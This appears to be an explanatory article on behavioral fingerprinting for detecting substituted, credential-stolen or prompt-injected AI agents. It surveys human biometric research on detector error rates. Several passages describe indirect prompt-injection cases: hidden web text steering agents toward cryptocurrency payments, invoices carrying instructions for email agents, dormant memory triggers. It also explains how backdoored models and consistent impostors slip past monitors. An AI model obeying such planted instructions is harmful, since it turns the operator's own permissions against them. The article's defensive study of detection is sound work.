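# Behavioral fingerprinting to detect compromised or substituted AI agents during a session

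## How an agent can be compromised or replaced during a session

Behavioral fingerprinting is a way of recognizing an AI agent by how it writes, which actions it takes and when it takes them. The fingerprint is a statistical description built from recorded behavior known to be genuine. Later behavior that differs enough from it raises an alarm. The idea comes from computer security for human users, where a bank may keep checking a customer's typing rhythm after login. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) still described its use for agents as an emerging area of research.

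An agent can be compromised or replaced during a session if a different model takes over, an unauthorized person has its credentials, or the original model follows the wrong instructions. Identifying which model is acting is a separate problem from identifying whose purpose its actions serve, and a fingerprint that works for one may be useless for the other.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a company has a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' mail, compares their offers and pays their invoices. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text consists of requests, known as tool calls, to do things such as open a message, fetch a price list or pay an invoice. The harness executes each request and returns the result, and the model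 then produces its next request. In this example, the harness runs on the company's own computers, while the model runs on someone else's, and the company pays to use it.

A session is one stretch of an agent's work, from when the agent starts until it stops, though some sources use the word differently. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the rules for logging in to online services from the US standards agency NIST, ties a session to a secret that a program and a service share until logout or timeout. *Scaling Managed Agents*, the AI company Anthropic's account of how it hosts agents, uses the word for the log of events. A clearer name for that log is the trajectory, the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls, arguments and results in one session.

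The trajectory can differ from what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the purchasing agent, the outcome is whose bank account received the money.

Both the model and the harness affect an agent's trajectory. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models in three coding-agent harnesses. They fitted a separate reference for each harness because the same model can take different steps in different harnesses.

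### Three events behind the word "compromised"

In substitution, the service runs a different model from the one it claims to run, for all or part of a session. Providers have an obvious financial motive, since they can answer a fraction of requests with an older or smaller model and bill for the expensive one. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing such services, points out that no single response reveals this. Resellers create more opportunities for substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes gateways that put many vendors' models behind one address, so the model that answers may not be the one the customer requested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found substitution widespread among them and warned that they switch models over time, so one check at the outset is not enough. If the switch happens during a session, at a point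 called the handoff, the new model inherits the whole history and continues with the same harness, keys and assigned task. For example, the model that the company chose might read the mail and compare the offers, and a cheaper one might then approve the payment.

In credential takeover, another person or program uses the agent's valid keys or session. Agents often handle access tokens, API keys and session cookies while using tools (*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, 2026), and anyone who copies one of these may be able to act as the agent. The account and its permissions stay the same, but the intruder can run a different model, the same model, or a script with no model. Shared keys make the intruder harder to notice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as identities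 in their own right.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, and the model follows them. The attacker needs neither the model nor the keys. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer visiting agents into cryptocurrency payments. In October 2026, the email-security firm Sublime Security reported an invoice-fraud campaign, very similar to the purchasing example, that added instructions for email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that a human reader saw only the ordinary fraudulent invoice.

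An attacker can plant instructions in one session that the agent acts on in a later one. Huang and colleagues analyze instructions that lie dormant in an agent's long-term memory until an event triggers them. If the trigger comes early in a session, comparing the agent's behavior at the start and end of that session might reveal no change.

| Event | Model | Holder of the credentials | Instructions in force | Login check |
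|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Different, for all or part of the session | The company | The company's | Passes |
| Credential takeover | Any model, or none | An intruder, often alongside the company | The intruder's | Passes |
| Indirect prompt injection | Unchanged | The company | Partly the attacker's | Passes |

One event can also lead to another. Anthropic describes an earlier design of its own in which the code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. An injection then only had to get the model to read its own surroundings, and an attacker who obtained the tokens could start fresh sessions with them. (Anthropic's remedy was to keep the tokens out of reach of that code.)

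### A perfect test of model identity should pass an injected agent

Wang and colleagues define substitution formally. Let c be the name under which the service offers the model, M(c) the set of models that name legitimately covers (a single version or a documented group of aliases), and Mₜ the model that answers call t. Substitution has occurred if Mₜ ∉ M(c) for some call t while the session presents the name c. The definition applies regardless of instructions, payments or harm, and even if the replacement is no worse than the original.

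Suppose a test raises an alarm exactly when this condition holds. The purchasing agent receives an email with instructions to send its next payment to a new account, and it complies. Every call still goes to a model in M(c), so the test correctly raises no alarm, because the genuine model is making the payment.

A model can also be replaced without changing the agent's purpose. A cheaper substitute may compare the offers sensibly and pay the right invoices, in which case a perfect test of purpose should pass it. Credential takeover may or may not involve a change of model. An intruder who runs the same model in a copy of the same harness would pass any test of model identity while emptying the company's account.

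In practice, test errors can make a compromised agent look like a substituted one. An agent compromised by prompt injection may call unusual tools in an unusual order, which could well trigger a detector built to tell models apart. An operator who took the alarm to mean that the provider had swapped the model would blame the wrong party.

Neither test covers some failures, such as the backdoors in a model's weights that *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) discusses. These backdoors produce no unusual behavior until a specific trigger appears. A fingerprint measures how far an agent's behavior departs from a reference, and here the reference comes from the backdoored model.

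### What each observer can record

In the setting of *API-TAIL*, the customer of a model service sees only the returned text. The customer has no access to the weights, the provider's logs or the routing between models, and so has to infer the model from its output.

The agent's operator, often the same company, has a richer record because its own harness can log every tool call with its arguments and result. A dishonest provider can alter the messages it sends, but it can't rewrite what the company's machines then executed. The log doesn't include the reason for each action, however. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) examines the controls of supercomputing centers for this gap. Logins establish who the user is, file permissions establish what the account may open, accounting records show what the account consumed, and action logs show which actions the agent selected.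 None of them shows whether an action came from the user's request or from text that an attacker planted. Li argues that to show this, the agent or its harness would have to record the task and link each later action to it.

The owner of a website that the agent visits can observe less of its behavior. NIST lists what a service may evaluate during a session: patterns, speed and timing of use, typing cadence, browser and device characteristics, location and network address. These signals could reveal a stolen token being used on an unfamiliar machine. They are much less useful for detecting a swapped model, because the traffic still comes from the company's harness, and the site's owner sees neither the company's instructions nor what the agent does elsewhere.

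The model provider is in the best position to detect a compromised or substituted agent because it can know which model it ran and it receives the instructions, accumulated context and tool results that the harness sends. If the provider also hosts the harness, as in Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the session log holds every model call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct the whole run. But the provider cannot tell from a valid key who is using it, and it knows the company's purpose only as far as the instructions express it.

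The provider has the best evidence about substitution but is also the most likely to be responsible for it. The website's owner may have planted the injection. An operator who wants evidence that can withstand a challenge should therefore start with the records made on its own machines, even though they are less complete.

### Why a valid login does not settle the matter

NIST defines authentication as the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic key. The proof applies only to the moment of authentication, but the session continues for as long as the software holds the session secret. NIST forbids services from treating an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may remain valid long after the user has left.

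Even a fresh proof does not verify the important things about an agent. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as a difference between container and content. Current mechanisms authenticate a token, a certificate or a signed description of the agent, but not the model's weights, the instructions that limit its task, or the intent behind its next tool call. When an injection redirects an agent mid-session, the token still has its correct signature and a hash (a short digest) of the model still matches. Signed messages have a similar limitation. They prevent impersonation and tampering in transit, but a compromised agent signs its own messages, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* observes. Cryptographic schemes that bind a credential to particular software or hardware help against theft and copying, but not against injection.

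Li calls the result a hijacked authorized agent. For example, a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a computing job failed in project A. A poisoned log file directs the agent to read project B's data, and the operating system records only permitted activity by that user. The purchasing agent has the same problem, since its permission to pay invoices also covers fraudulent ones. Li argues from what the controls record and reports no attack rates, so the paper establishes that the gap exists but not how often attackers exploit it.

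NIST supplements the login with session monitoring, sometimes called continuous authentication, which is the ongoing evaluation of a session's characteristics to detect fraud. Whether this can work for agents is disputed. The same prompt may lead an agent to different actions on successive runs, so a single action is poor evidence of identity, but models can still differ in how often they take particular actions. Wang and colleagues identified the right model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of samples, depending on the harness, with each sample combining six runs of small coding tasks. Otsuka and colleagues therefore go too far when they assert at one point that this variation prevents behavior from serving as an identity signal for an agent, and they later recommend that credential checks include the detection of unusual behavior. Because the variation rules out certainty, a behavioral check needs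 error rates.

### How to count a detector's mistakes

Every check begins with enrollment, the collection of behavior known to be genuine. Wang and colleagues enrolled each model in each harness with 15 samples of six runs each, or 90 runs in total. The verifier uses these samples to build a template, which it stores as a reference. Their system converts each sample into a list of 272 numbers, so the template for one model is built from 15 lists. The verifier then scores a new sample by its similarity to the template and accepts it if the score meets a threshold.

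Suppose that a company tries out a detector on 1,000 genuine sessions and 100 impostor sessions. It rejects 20 of the genuine ones and accepts 5 of the impostors. Most of the usual measures follow from such counts (the figures are invented):

| Measure | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | Share of impostor samples that the detector accepts | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| False reject rate | Share of genuine samples that it rejects | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
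| Equal error rate | Error rate at the threshold where both rates are equal | A stricter threshold accepts 3 of 100 impostors and rejects 30 of 1,000 genuine sessions: 3% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random attacked case scores as more suspicious than a random clean one; 0.5 is guessing | At 0.9, the attacked session scores higher in about 90 of 100 random pairs |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are true | 95 true alarms of 115, or 83% |
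| Closed-set identification | Choice among enrolled models only | With 24 models enrolled, a random guess is right about 4% of the time |
| Open-set identification | The same choice, with "unknown" as a further answer | With 24 models enrolled, 25 possible answers |

A stricter threshold lets in fewer impostors but rejects more genuine sessions. The equal error rate summarizes this trade-off at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, which an operator may have no reason to use. In a current evaluation of iris recognition, NIST has dropped it and instead fixes one error rate and compares systems on the other. Precision also depends on the mix of sessions, and it falls as attacks become rarer.

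"False positive" refers to opposite errors in neighboring fields. NIST's iris evaluation uses it for accepting the wrong person, while *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which presents a method for auditing resellers of model access, uses it for wrongly accusing an honest service. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this confusion.

"Genuine" is also ambiguous, so an error rate means little unless its author says which question the test was for. An injected session is genuine if the question is which model acted, but an attack if the question is whose purpose the session served. A perfect test of model identity would accept all of 100 injected sessions, which is a false reject rate of 0% for the first question and a false accept rate of 100% for the second.

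Closed-set results tend to overstate how well a detector works. Grother and Micheals, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, showed that open-set identification is the general problem, and that verification and closed-set identification are special cases of it. Verification checks a single claimed identity, so it has one enrolled subject. Closed-set identification has no false accept rate, because every sample comes from someone enrolled. When Wang and colleagues added models that they had not enrolled, from the same families as the enrolled ones, their system's balanced accuracy (which gives known and unknown models equal weight) was about 80%. This open-set figure is more relevant to the purchasing company, because a dishonest reseller can pick a model that nobody has enrolled.

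## How people are authenticated continuously, and how often it errs

In the 19th century, telegraph dispatchers could tell operators apart by the rhythm of their keying, according to *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (Khan, Devlen and colleagues, 2023). Researchers have since tried to recognize people by their typing, mouse movement, touchscreen strokes, gait and eye movement. They have also made mistakes in measuring their detectors' performance that anyone testing a detector for AI agents could easily repeat.

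### From keystrokes to a lockout

Authenticating people involves the same steps as authenticating agents: enrolling them, building a template, computing a score and applying a threshold. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) describes how the system repeats the comparison throughout the session and, if the score falls too low, asks for further proof of identity or ends the session.

Spy Hunter, a small typing system that Manandhar, Wolf and Borowczak present in *Dynamic Anonymized Evaluation for Behavioral Continuous Authentication* (2019), is simple enough to follow from start to finish. A background program notes when each key goes down and comes up, but not which key it is, so the system never stores a password. If key i goes down at time dᵢ and comes up at time uᵢ, each pair of successive keystrokes gives four numbers:

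| Interval | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hold time | uᵢ − dᵢ | 95 ms |
| Release to next press | dᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ | 45 ms |
| Press to next press | dᵢ₊₁ − dᵢ | 140 ms |
| Release to next release | uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ | 125 ms |

(In this invented example, the first key is down from 0 to 95 milliseconds and the second from 140 to 220.)

Twenty volunteers each typed 2,000 characters in answer to a prompt and another 2,000 while using their computers as they liked. The first evaluation used 1,500 characters from each set to build the template and the other 500 to test it. The template is a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary around the genuine user's data and labels anything outside it as foreign. It needs no examples of impostors, which a defender rarely has.

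The system then scores new typing one block at a time. The version that worked best locked the typist out if its confidence that a block came from an intruder exceeded 65%. Otherwise, it let the typist continue to the next block.

Block length strongly affects how quickly the system detects an intruder. During free typing, blocks of 30 characters exposed an intruder after 1.8 blocks on average, or about 55 keystrokes. With blocks of 100 characters, detection took about 257 keystrokes. The longer blocks reduced false rejects from 5% to 2.25% but raised false accepts from zero to 1.5%, although more evidence per block should reduce both. False accepts probably rose because the test counted an intruder as accepted only if they went undetected through all the test data, and 500 characters contain 16 full blocks of 30 but only 5 blocks of 100, so the longer blocks gave the system fewer chances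 to catch anyone.

The published false reject rates may also be lower than the true rates. If each of 20 genuine users takes one test, the rate must be a multiple of 5%. The published rates are multiples of 0.25%, or 1 in 400, and there are 400 ways to pair 20 typists with 20 templates. Only 20 of those pairs are genuine, so if Manandhar and colleagues divided by all 400, a reported false reject rate of 5% would mean that the system rejected every genuine user.

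Frank, Biedert and colleagues (2012), in *Touchalytics*, show more clearly how a longer window reduces error, because they measured the error of each decision separately. They had 41 people read texts and compare pictures on a phone, and described every finger stroke using 30 features, including its position, speed, pressure and the area of screen it covered. With one stroke per decision, the equal error rate was about 13%. When they averaged the scores of 11 or 12 strokes, it fell to between 2% and 3%, and using up to 20 strokes did not lower it further.

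The median user took 11 seconds to make eleven strokes when flipping between pictures and 43 seconds when reading. An intruder can use the phone freely for that long before the system makes its first decision. After that, the system can decide again at every stroke by using a sliding window, in which each new stroke replaces the oldest one. The initial delay is a serious problem for agents because the purchasing agent can pay an invoice with a single tool call, so a detector that needs eleven actions might report the theft only after the money is gone.

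### Error rates for typing, mouse movement and touch

The largest public test of authentication by typing is the Keystroke Verification Challenge, which Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues describe in *KVC-onGoing* (2024). Its data come from more than 185,000 people, who each read, memorized and typed 15 English sentences of about 50 keystrokes. For each person in the test set, the organizers used five sentences for enrollment, the other ten as genuine samples, and 20 sentences by other people as impostor samples. Half of the impostors were of the same sex and age group as that person.

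Eight systems competed on the same data. Their equal error rates on desktop keyboards ranged from 3.33% to 10.85%, and the lowest rate on phones was 3.61%. But at a threshold an operator might actually choose, with false accepts held to 1%, the lowest false reject rate was 11.96% on desktops and 17.44% on phones, or roughly one genuine sample in eight and one in six. The test conditions were also favorable, because each person typed all the sentences in one sitting, on one device, and copied text instead of composing it.

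People are easier to recognize from fixed text, such as a password, than from free text because the system compares the same keys each time. In an early experiment by Monrose and Rubin, which *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020) recounts, correct identifications fell from 90% to 23% when both the profiles and the test samples changed from fixed to free text. More recent methods do far better, but *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) still reports an equal error rate of 10.05% for free typing against 3.77% for passwords. These figures come from different data sets, so the type of text may not account for the whole gap. Longer samples also help. *TypeNet* (2020) mentions an earlier free-text method that made almost no errors but needed samples of 500 keystrokes.

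The standard benchmark for passwords is Killourhy and Maxion's *Keystroke Dynamics*, which contains the timings of 51 people who each typed a password 400 times, along with a script for evaluating detectors. Their paper *Comparing anomaly-detection algorithms for keystroke dynamics* (2009) explains that they created it because conditions in earlier studies were too inconsistent to show which detector was best. They ran 14 detectors on the same data, and the best had an equal error rate of 9.6%. A later detector has reduced the rate to 5.97% on the same test.

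The results for mouse movement are much harder to interpret. *Intrusion Detection Using Mouse Dynamics* (Antal and Egyed-Zsigmond, 2018) lists a dozen experiments that judged users on anything from six seconds of movement to 2,000 separate actions. Some recorded ordinary work, while others had people play a memory game or repeat a fixed sequence of movements.

| Behavior | People tested | Evidence per decision | Equal error rate | Source |
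|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing a password | 51 | One password | 9.6% (best of 14 detectors) | Killourhy and Maxion |
| Copying sentences, desktop | 15,000 | One sentence | 3.33% (best of 8 systems) | Stragapede and colleagues |
| Copying sentences, phone | 5,000 | One sentence | 3.61% (best of 8 systems) | Stragapede and colleagues |
| Mouse, ordinary work | 22 | 2,000 actions | 2.46% | Ahmed and Traore, in the list by Antal and Egyed-Zsigmond |
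| Mouse, ordinary work | 25 | 30 actions | 8.53% | Feher and colleagues, in the same list |
| Mouse, ordinary work | 10 | 100 movements | 9.8% | Hinbarji and colleagues, in the same list |
| Touch, later session on the same day | 41 | 11 strokes | 2% to 3% | Frank and colleagues |

### Why these figures do not rank the methods

The 2.46% for mouse movement required 2,000 actions, while the 3.33% for typing required one sentence, so the table doesn't show that mouse movement identifies people better than typing does. The populations, tasks, gaps between sessions and less visible choices in the analysis also differ.

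One such choice is whether to set one threshold for everyone or tune it to each user and then average the users' equal error rates. *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* (2023) computes both for its own systems and notes that individual thresholds give better results but require many samples from each user. A reader who sees only "equal error rate" can't tell which kind it is.

The choice of training data can matter even more. In real use, the enrollment data are all collected before the samples to be judged. A researcher who picks training samples at random from a finished recording lets the detector learn from the user's future behavior. Another shortcut is to train the detector on data from the same people who will later play the impostors, although a real defender seldom has data on the actual impostor.

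Eberz and colleagues measured both effects in *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (2017). Random selection made error rates look up to 81% lower, and including the impostors made them look up to 63% lower. At those extremes, a detector's true equal error rate of 10% would be reported as 1.9% or 3.7%. Of the 25 papers they reviewed, 13 used at least one of the shortcuts and another 6 did not explain what they had done.

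*Touchalytics* reports a median equal error rate of 0% within a single session, but Frank and colleagues simulated that case by drawing training and test strokes at random from all the sessions. Their tests across sessions are more believable because they kept the training and test strokes in separate sessions. After a week, the median error was between 0% and 4%, though it was much higher for a number of users. People's behavior also changes over longer periods, so *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) followed typists for eight weeks.

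Antal and Egyed-Zsigmond found a similar pattern in mouse data from ten people. Within the long training sessions, their method reached a perfect AUROC of 1 with only 13 actions per decision. On the separate test sessions, some with as few as four actions, it reached 0.92.

A detector may also learn to recognize the equipment. Frank and colleagues mention a suspicion that one of the best mouse results arose because every user had worked on a different computer. In their own data, error rates were about two percentage points higher when all the users had the same phone. They could not determine the cause from such small groups, so they advised readers to ignore differences of less than two points. By that standard, much of the ordering in the table would not be meaningful.

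Finally, differences between tasks can mask differences between people. In *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, Eberz (2018) recorded the eye movements of ten people as they read, wrote, browsed and watched videos. When enrollment and testing used the same task, the equal error rate stayed below 5%. When the system enrolled people on a dark video and tested them on a bright page of text, or the reverse, the rate rose to almost 50%, about the same as guessing. The main cause was pupil width, which responds to light, and correcting for screen brightness reduced the error to 18.7%. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate reference for each coding harness because of a similar problem. A template built while the purchasing agent spent a week comparing offers might likewise be of little use for checking it on a day of paying invoices.

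### How an average hides the impostors who are never caught

Even an honestly measured average false accept rate doesn't show whether the false accepts are spread over all impostors or belong to a few. The difference is important in continuous authentication, more so than at a login, because an impostor in a monitored session has to pass every check, while one at a login needs to succeed only once.

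Suppose 100 impostors each take over a session, and two systems check them once a minute. Both systems have a false accept rate of 10%. In system A, every impostor has a 10% chance of passing each check, independently of the other checks. In system B, 90 of the impostors fail every check, and the other 10 behave so much like their victims that they pass every time.

| Impostors still at work after | System A (expected) | System B |
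|---|---|---|
| 1 check | 10 | 10 |
| 2 checks | 1 | 10 |
| 3 checks | 0.1 | 10 |
| 60 checks | Practically none | 10 |

System A almost certainly catches every impostor within a few minutes, while System B would not catch its last ten even if it ran all year. A paper that reported only the average would make the two look equally good. Eberz and colleagues call errors like System B's systematic, and found them very common in the 16 data sets they examined.

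The eye-movement data in Eberz's thesis show that a detector with a lower equal error rate can be far worse at catching impostors. The full system, tested on 20 people recorded over two weeks, had an equal error rate of 3.92%. Removing the measurement of pupil width improved the rate slightly, to 3.67%. Eberz then set each version's threshold so that it never rejected a genuine user. The full system missed 2.7% of impostors for the whole recording, while the version without pupil width missed 31.7%. Removing pupil width also raised the median time to detection from 27.5 seconds to more than five minutes.

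Eberz and colleagues recommend using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to summarize how unevenly false accepts are distributed across pairs of impostor and victim. It is 0 if every pair contributes equally and close to 1 if a few pairs contribute nearly all of them. Touchscreen strokes had a coefficient of 0.75, and no impostor passed more than 40% of the checks against any victim. Eye movement with all features had coefficients between 0.87 and 0.92, and some impostors passed every check.

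The Gini coefficient is a poor guide on its own, however, because it does not measure the number of errors. A system that always accepted every impostor would get 0, the best possible score. One of the gait data sets had the lowest coefficient, 0.59, but also the largest share of pairs in which the impostor always passed, 12%. In the eye-movement data for reading, the coefficient was 0.95, but no impostor passed more than 21% of the checks.

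This weakens the paper's claim that adding a distinctive feature such as pupil width can make a system less secure by concentrating its errors. The coefficient did rise when the system used pupil width, but the share of pairs in which the impostor always passed fell from 3–9% to 1–2%. Eberz prefers the coefficient because, as he rightly notes, a direct count is unreliable when there are few samples per pair. But the share of impostors who are never caught matters more to an operator, and collecting more data would make the count more reliable.

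An uneven distribution of false rejects, however, may be welcome. If the system constantly wrongly rejects three employees but works for everyone else, the company can give those three another way to prove who they are, whereas occasional false rejects for everyone would interrupt work across the whole company.

### Counting actions until a lockout

Some researchers now count user actions instead of samples. The average number of impostor actions is how many keystrokes, strokes or commands an impostor completes before the system locks them out. The average number of genuine actions is how many a genuine user completes before the system wrongly locks them out. A good system keeps the first number low and the second high. Operators can relate the first to the damage an impostor might do and the second to how much false lockouts annoy genuine users.

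Frank and colleagues give a simple formula for the genuine user. If the user makes a stroke every Tₛ seconds and the system decides at every stroke, the expected time to a false lockout is

T = Tₛ / FRR,

where FRR is the false reject rate. A reader makes a stroke every 3.9 seconds. At a false reject rate of 3%, which sounds respectable, the expected time is 130 seconds. Nobody would tolerate a phone that demanded a password every two minutes.

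Frank and colleagues therefore propose to lock the phone only after several rejections in a row. If the errors were independent, requiring two in a row would raise the expected wait before a false lockout from 33 decisions to about 1,140, or from about two minutes to more than an hour. But successive windows of 11 strokes share 10 strokes, so an odd movement that spoils one decision will probably spoil the next. The real gain is smaller, and only a test on continuous recordings can show by how much.

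The average for impostors has its own weakness, because it depends on when the experiment ends if some impostors are never caught. Of the two invented systems, system A catches impostors after 1.1 checks on average. System B catches 90 impostors after one check and never catches the other 10, so its average is 6.9 checks if the experiment stops after 60 and 60.9 if it stops after 600. If the researcher leaves out the 10 who were never caught, the average is exactly 1, and system B looks better than system A. Eberz notes that the proposal to count impostor actions came with a recommendation to also report how many impostors went undetected, and the average means little without that number.

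In all of these measurements, the impostors also made no effort to behave like their victims. The usual experiment compares one volunteer's data with another volunteer's template, so the results are closer to a best case for the defender than to a forecast of how well a determined attacker would do.

### Catching a stranger from the commands

Most of the signals above depend on a human body, so they do not carry over directly to agents. However, the commands a person types into a Unix system form a record much like an agent's list of tool calls. Since at least the 1990s, computer security researchers have tried to use such records to detect masqueraders, people who use someone else's account.

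Much of the later work builds on experiments by Schonlau and colleagues, who simulated intrusions by inserting stretches of other users' commands into real users' command histories. The detector had to find the foreign blocks, each 100 commands long. One approach estimates how often each command follows each of the others in the user's past, then tests whether a new block plausibly fits that pattern. A test of this kind detected about 78% of the foreign blocks and raised false alarms on about 6.6% of the genuine ones, or roughly one false alarm every 1,500 commands. An intruder would have typed 100 commands before the first decision.

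Maxion and Townsend got better results from a cruder model in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines* (2002). Their classifier, naive Bayes, ignores the order of the commands and looks only at how often each one occurs. For a block of commands c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, a detector of this type computes

score = Σ log [ P(cᵢ | user) / P(cᵢ | others) ].

If the compiler command makes up 10% of one user's history and 1% of everyone else's, the odds that this user typed the block rise tenfold each time it appears. A command that the user types less often than others do lowers the odds, and a small correction to the counts keeps a single new command from driving them to zero. Maxion and Townsend reported a 56% improvement in detection over the earlier experiments, with a false alarm rate of 1.3%. They also complained that most reports did not explain where a detector's errors came from. They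 analyzed why some users made better masqueraders than others, fifteen years before Eberz and colleagues raised the same issue for biometrics.

One limitation of these experiments is that the data consisted of commands without their file names or options, so deleting a temporary file looked the same as deleting someone's home directory. A log that recorded only the names of an agent's tools would have the same limitation, because payments to different recipients would look identical.

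The other limitation is that the simulated intruders were ordinary users doing their own work, whose commands were inserted into someone else's history. A detector that finds them has recognized a change of author, not necessarily an attack. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* makes this distinction and offers new data for studying attacks instead of author identification. Because a thief who doesn't know where the victim keeps things has to look for them, the method groups commands and Windows applications into categories and models how the user searches. In the paper's own experiments, it detected every masquerader, with a false positive rate of 1.4%.

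The two approaches to detecting masqueraders correspond closely to the two questions about agents. Command frequencies are evidence of who is acting, and an unusual amount of searching is evidence of what the person wants. Search behavior would probably help against an intruder who has stolen an agent's keys and is exploring what the keys give access to. It should help less against an injected instruction that names the exact file to read or account to pay, since the agent then has nothing to search for.

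### Recognizing the writer from a few lines

Stylometry identifies an author by habits of writing, such as the frequency of common words, punctuation marks and short sequences of letters. To check a user during a session, a system follows the same steps as in the typing test. It collects known writing, counts these features, and compares each new stretch of text with the stored counts. Stylometry was the natural choice for messages that arrive without keystroke timings, as an agent's output also does.

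Writing style is hard to check in a short text because each habit appears so few times. Every keystroke gives the typing test several measurements, so a block of 100 characters provides hundreds. The same block contains only about 20 words. If a writer uses "however" once in every 50 words, which would be an unusually strong habit, about two-thirds of such blocks will not include it. A check on writing style therefore needs more text, a combination of many weak features, or other evidence as well.

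Researchers have often combined writing style with other evidence. Manandhar and colleagues cite a system that used keystrokes, mouse movement and stylometry together, with a false accept rate below 0.1% and a false reject rate below 0.2%. They single out a measurement of mouse movement as particularly useful. The combined error rates don't measure how much writing style contributed, so they aren't evidence that writing style alone can identify a person within a session.

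Quoted text is also a problem for authentication by writing style, though typing rhythm largely avoids it. If an employee pastes a supplier's terms into an email, a detector that treated those words as the employee's own would flag an honest user. Agents constantly quote web pages, files and the results of their own tools, so a stylometric check would first have to separate the agent's own words from those it copied.

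## Identifying a model from its writing, actions and timing

Language models also differ in how they write, and a single answer is often enough to tell well-known ones apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier to name the model behind each response. It was right for 97.1% of responses not used in training, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

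Researchers have since tried to identify models from agents' conversations, their clicks on web pages and the steps they take to fix a program. They often succeed when the agent does the same kind of task in the same harness as during enrollment, but accuracy can fall to chance when the harness changes.

### From word counts to a name

The simplest classifiers count words. A common weighting, tf-idf, multiplies the number of times a term appears in a text by log(N/n), where N is the total number of texts and n is the number that contain the term. "The" occurs in nearly every text, so its weight is close to log 1 = 0. If an opening such as "Certainly!" occurs in 1 text out of 100, each occurrence adds about 4.6.

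Each text becomes a long list of weights, and the average of the lists from one model's known texts can serve as its template. The classifier assigns a new text f to the model whose template T has the highest cosine similarity,

cos(f, T) = f · T / (‖f‖ ‖T‖),

which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no weighted terms in common. Bullet points, bold type and short sequences of letters can go into the list in the same way as words.

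Sun and colleagues took a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers and trained it further on 10,000 responses from each model. To find out which features the network relied on, they altered the texts and measured the effect on accuracy. Shuffling the words of each response made little difference, so word choice alone must provide most of the identifying information. With four smaller open models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when the prompts asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased or translated the responses, which suggests that models differ in what they say as well as in how they say it.

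The start of a response is especially distinctive. The classifier was right about half the time when it saw only the first token (a word or part of a word). Its accuracy leveled off at about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so one long message from the purchasing agent might contain enough text to identify its model.

Related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This lower accuracy matters more to the purchasing company than the 97.1% result, because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious cheap substitute.

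Changing how a model samples its words, however, leaves few traces. Sun and colleagues ran one model at five settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and a classifier identified the temperature correctly only 37.9% of the time. Adjusting the temperature will therefore probably not make an agent look like a different model.

### Matching two conversations

Two agents that run on the same model may still write quite differently, because their operators give them different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) studied the influence of both the model and the system prompt in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*. They had a small model hold ordinary conversations with six models under 40 system prompts, on topics such as customer support and negotiation, and collected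 240,000 transcripts.

A simple classifier identified the model correctly 98% of the time from counts of words, characters and punctuation marks. It distinguished two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 95% accuracy, so models from the same family are not always as hard to tell apart as the Qwen models were. But the test conversations came from the same mix of prompts and topics as the training conversations, which makes the task easier than it would be with a prompt absent from the training data.

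Recognizing system prompts in this way takes about 1,000 labeled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which is impractical if operators keep revising their prompts. White and colleagues also tried to determine whether two conversations came from the same model and system prompt without enrolling either agent. They used a neural network that takes both transcripts as input and scores the pair. They trained it on conversations under 15 prompts and tested it on conversations under five new prompts. To make the test hard, they compared only agents that ran on the same model.

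With one pair of conversations, the AUROC was 0.77, whereas counting shared words reached only 0.59. Combining 50 conversations per agent raised the AUROC to 0.94. The error rates show the gain more clearly (a false accept here means taking two different agents for the same one):

| Conversation pairs | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 53.5% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 24.4% |
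| 10 | 5.0% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 3.8% |

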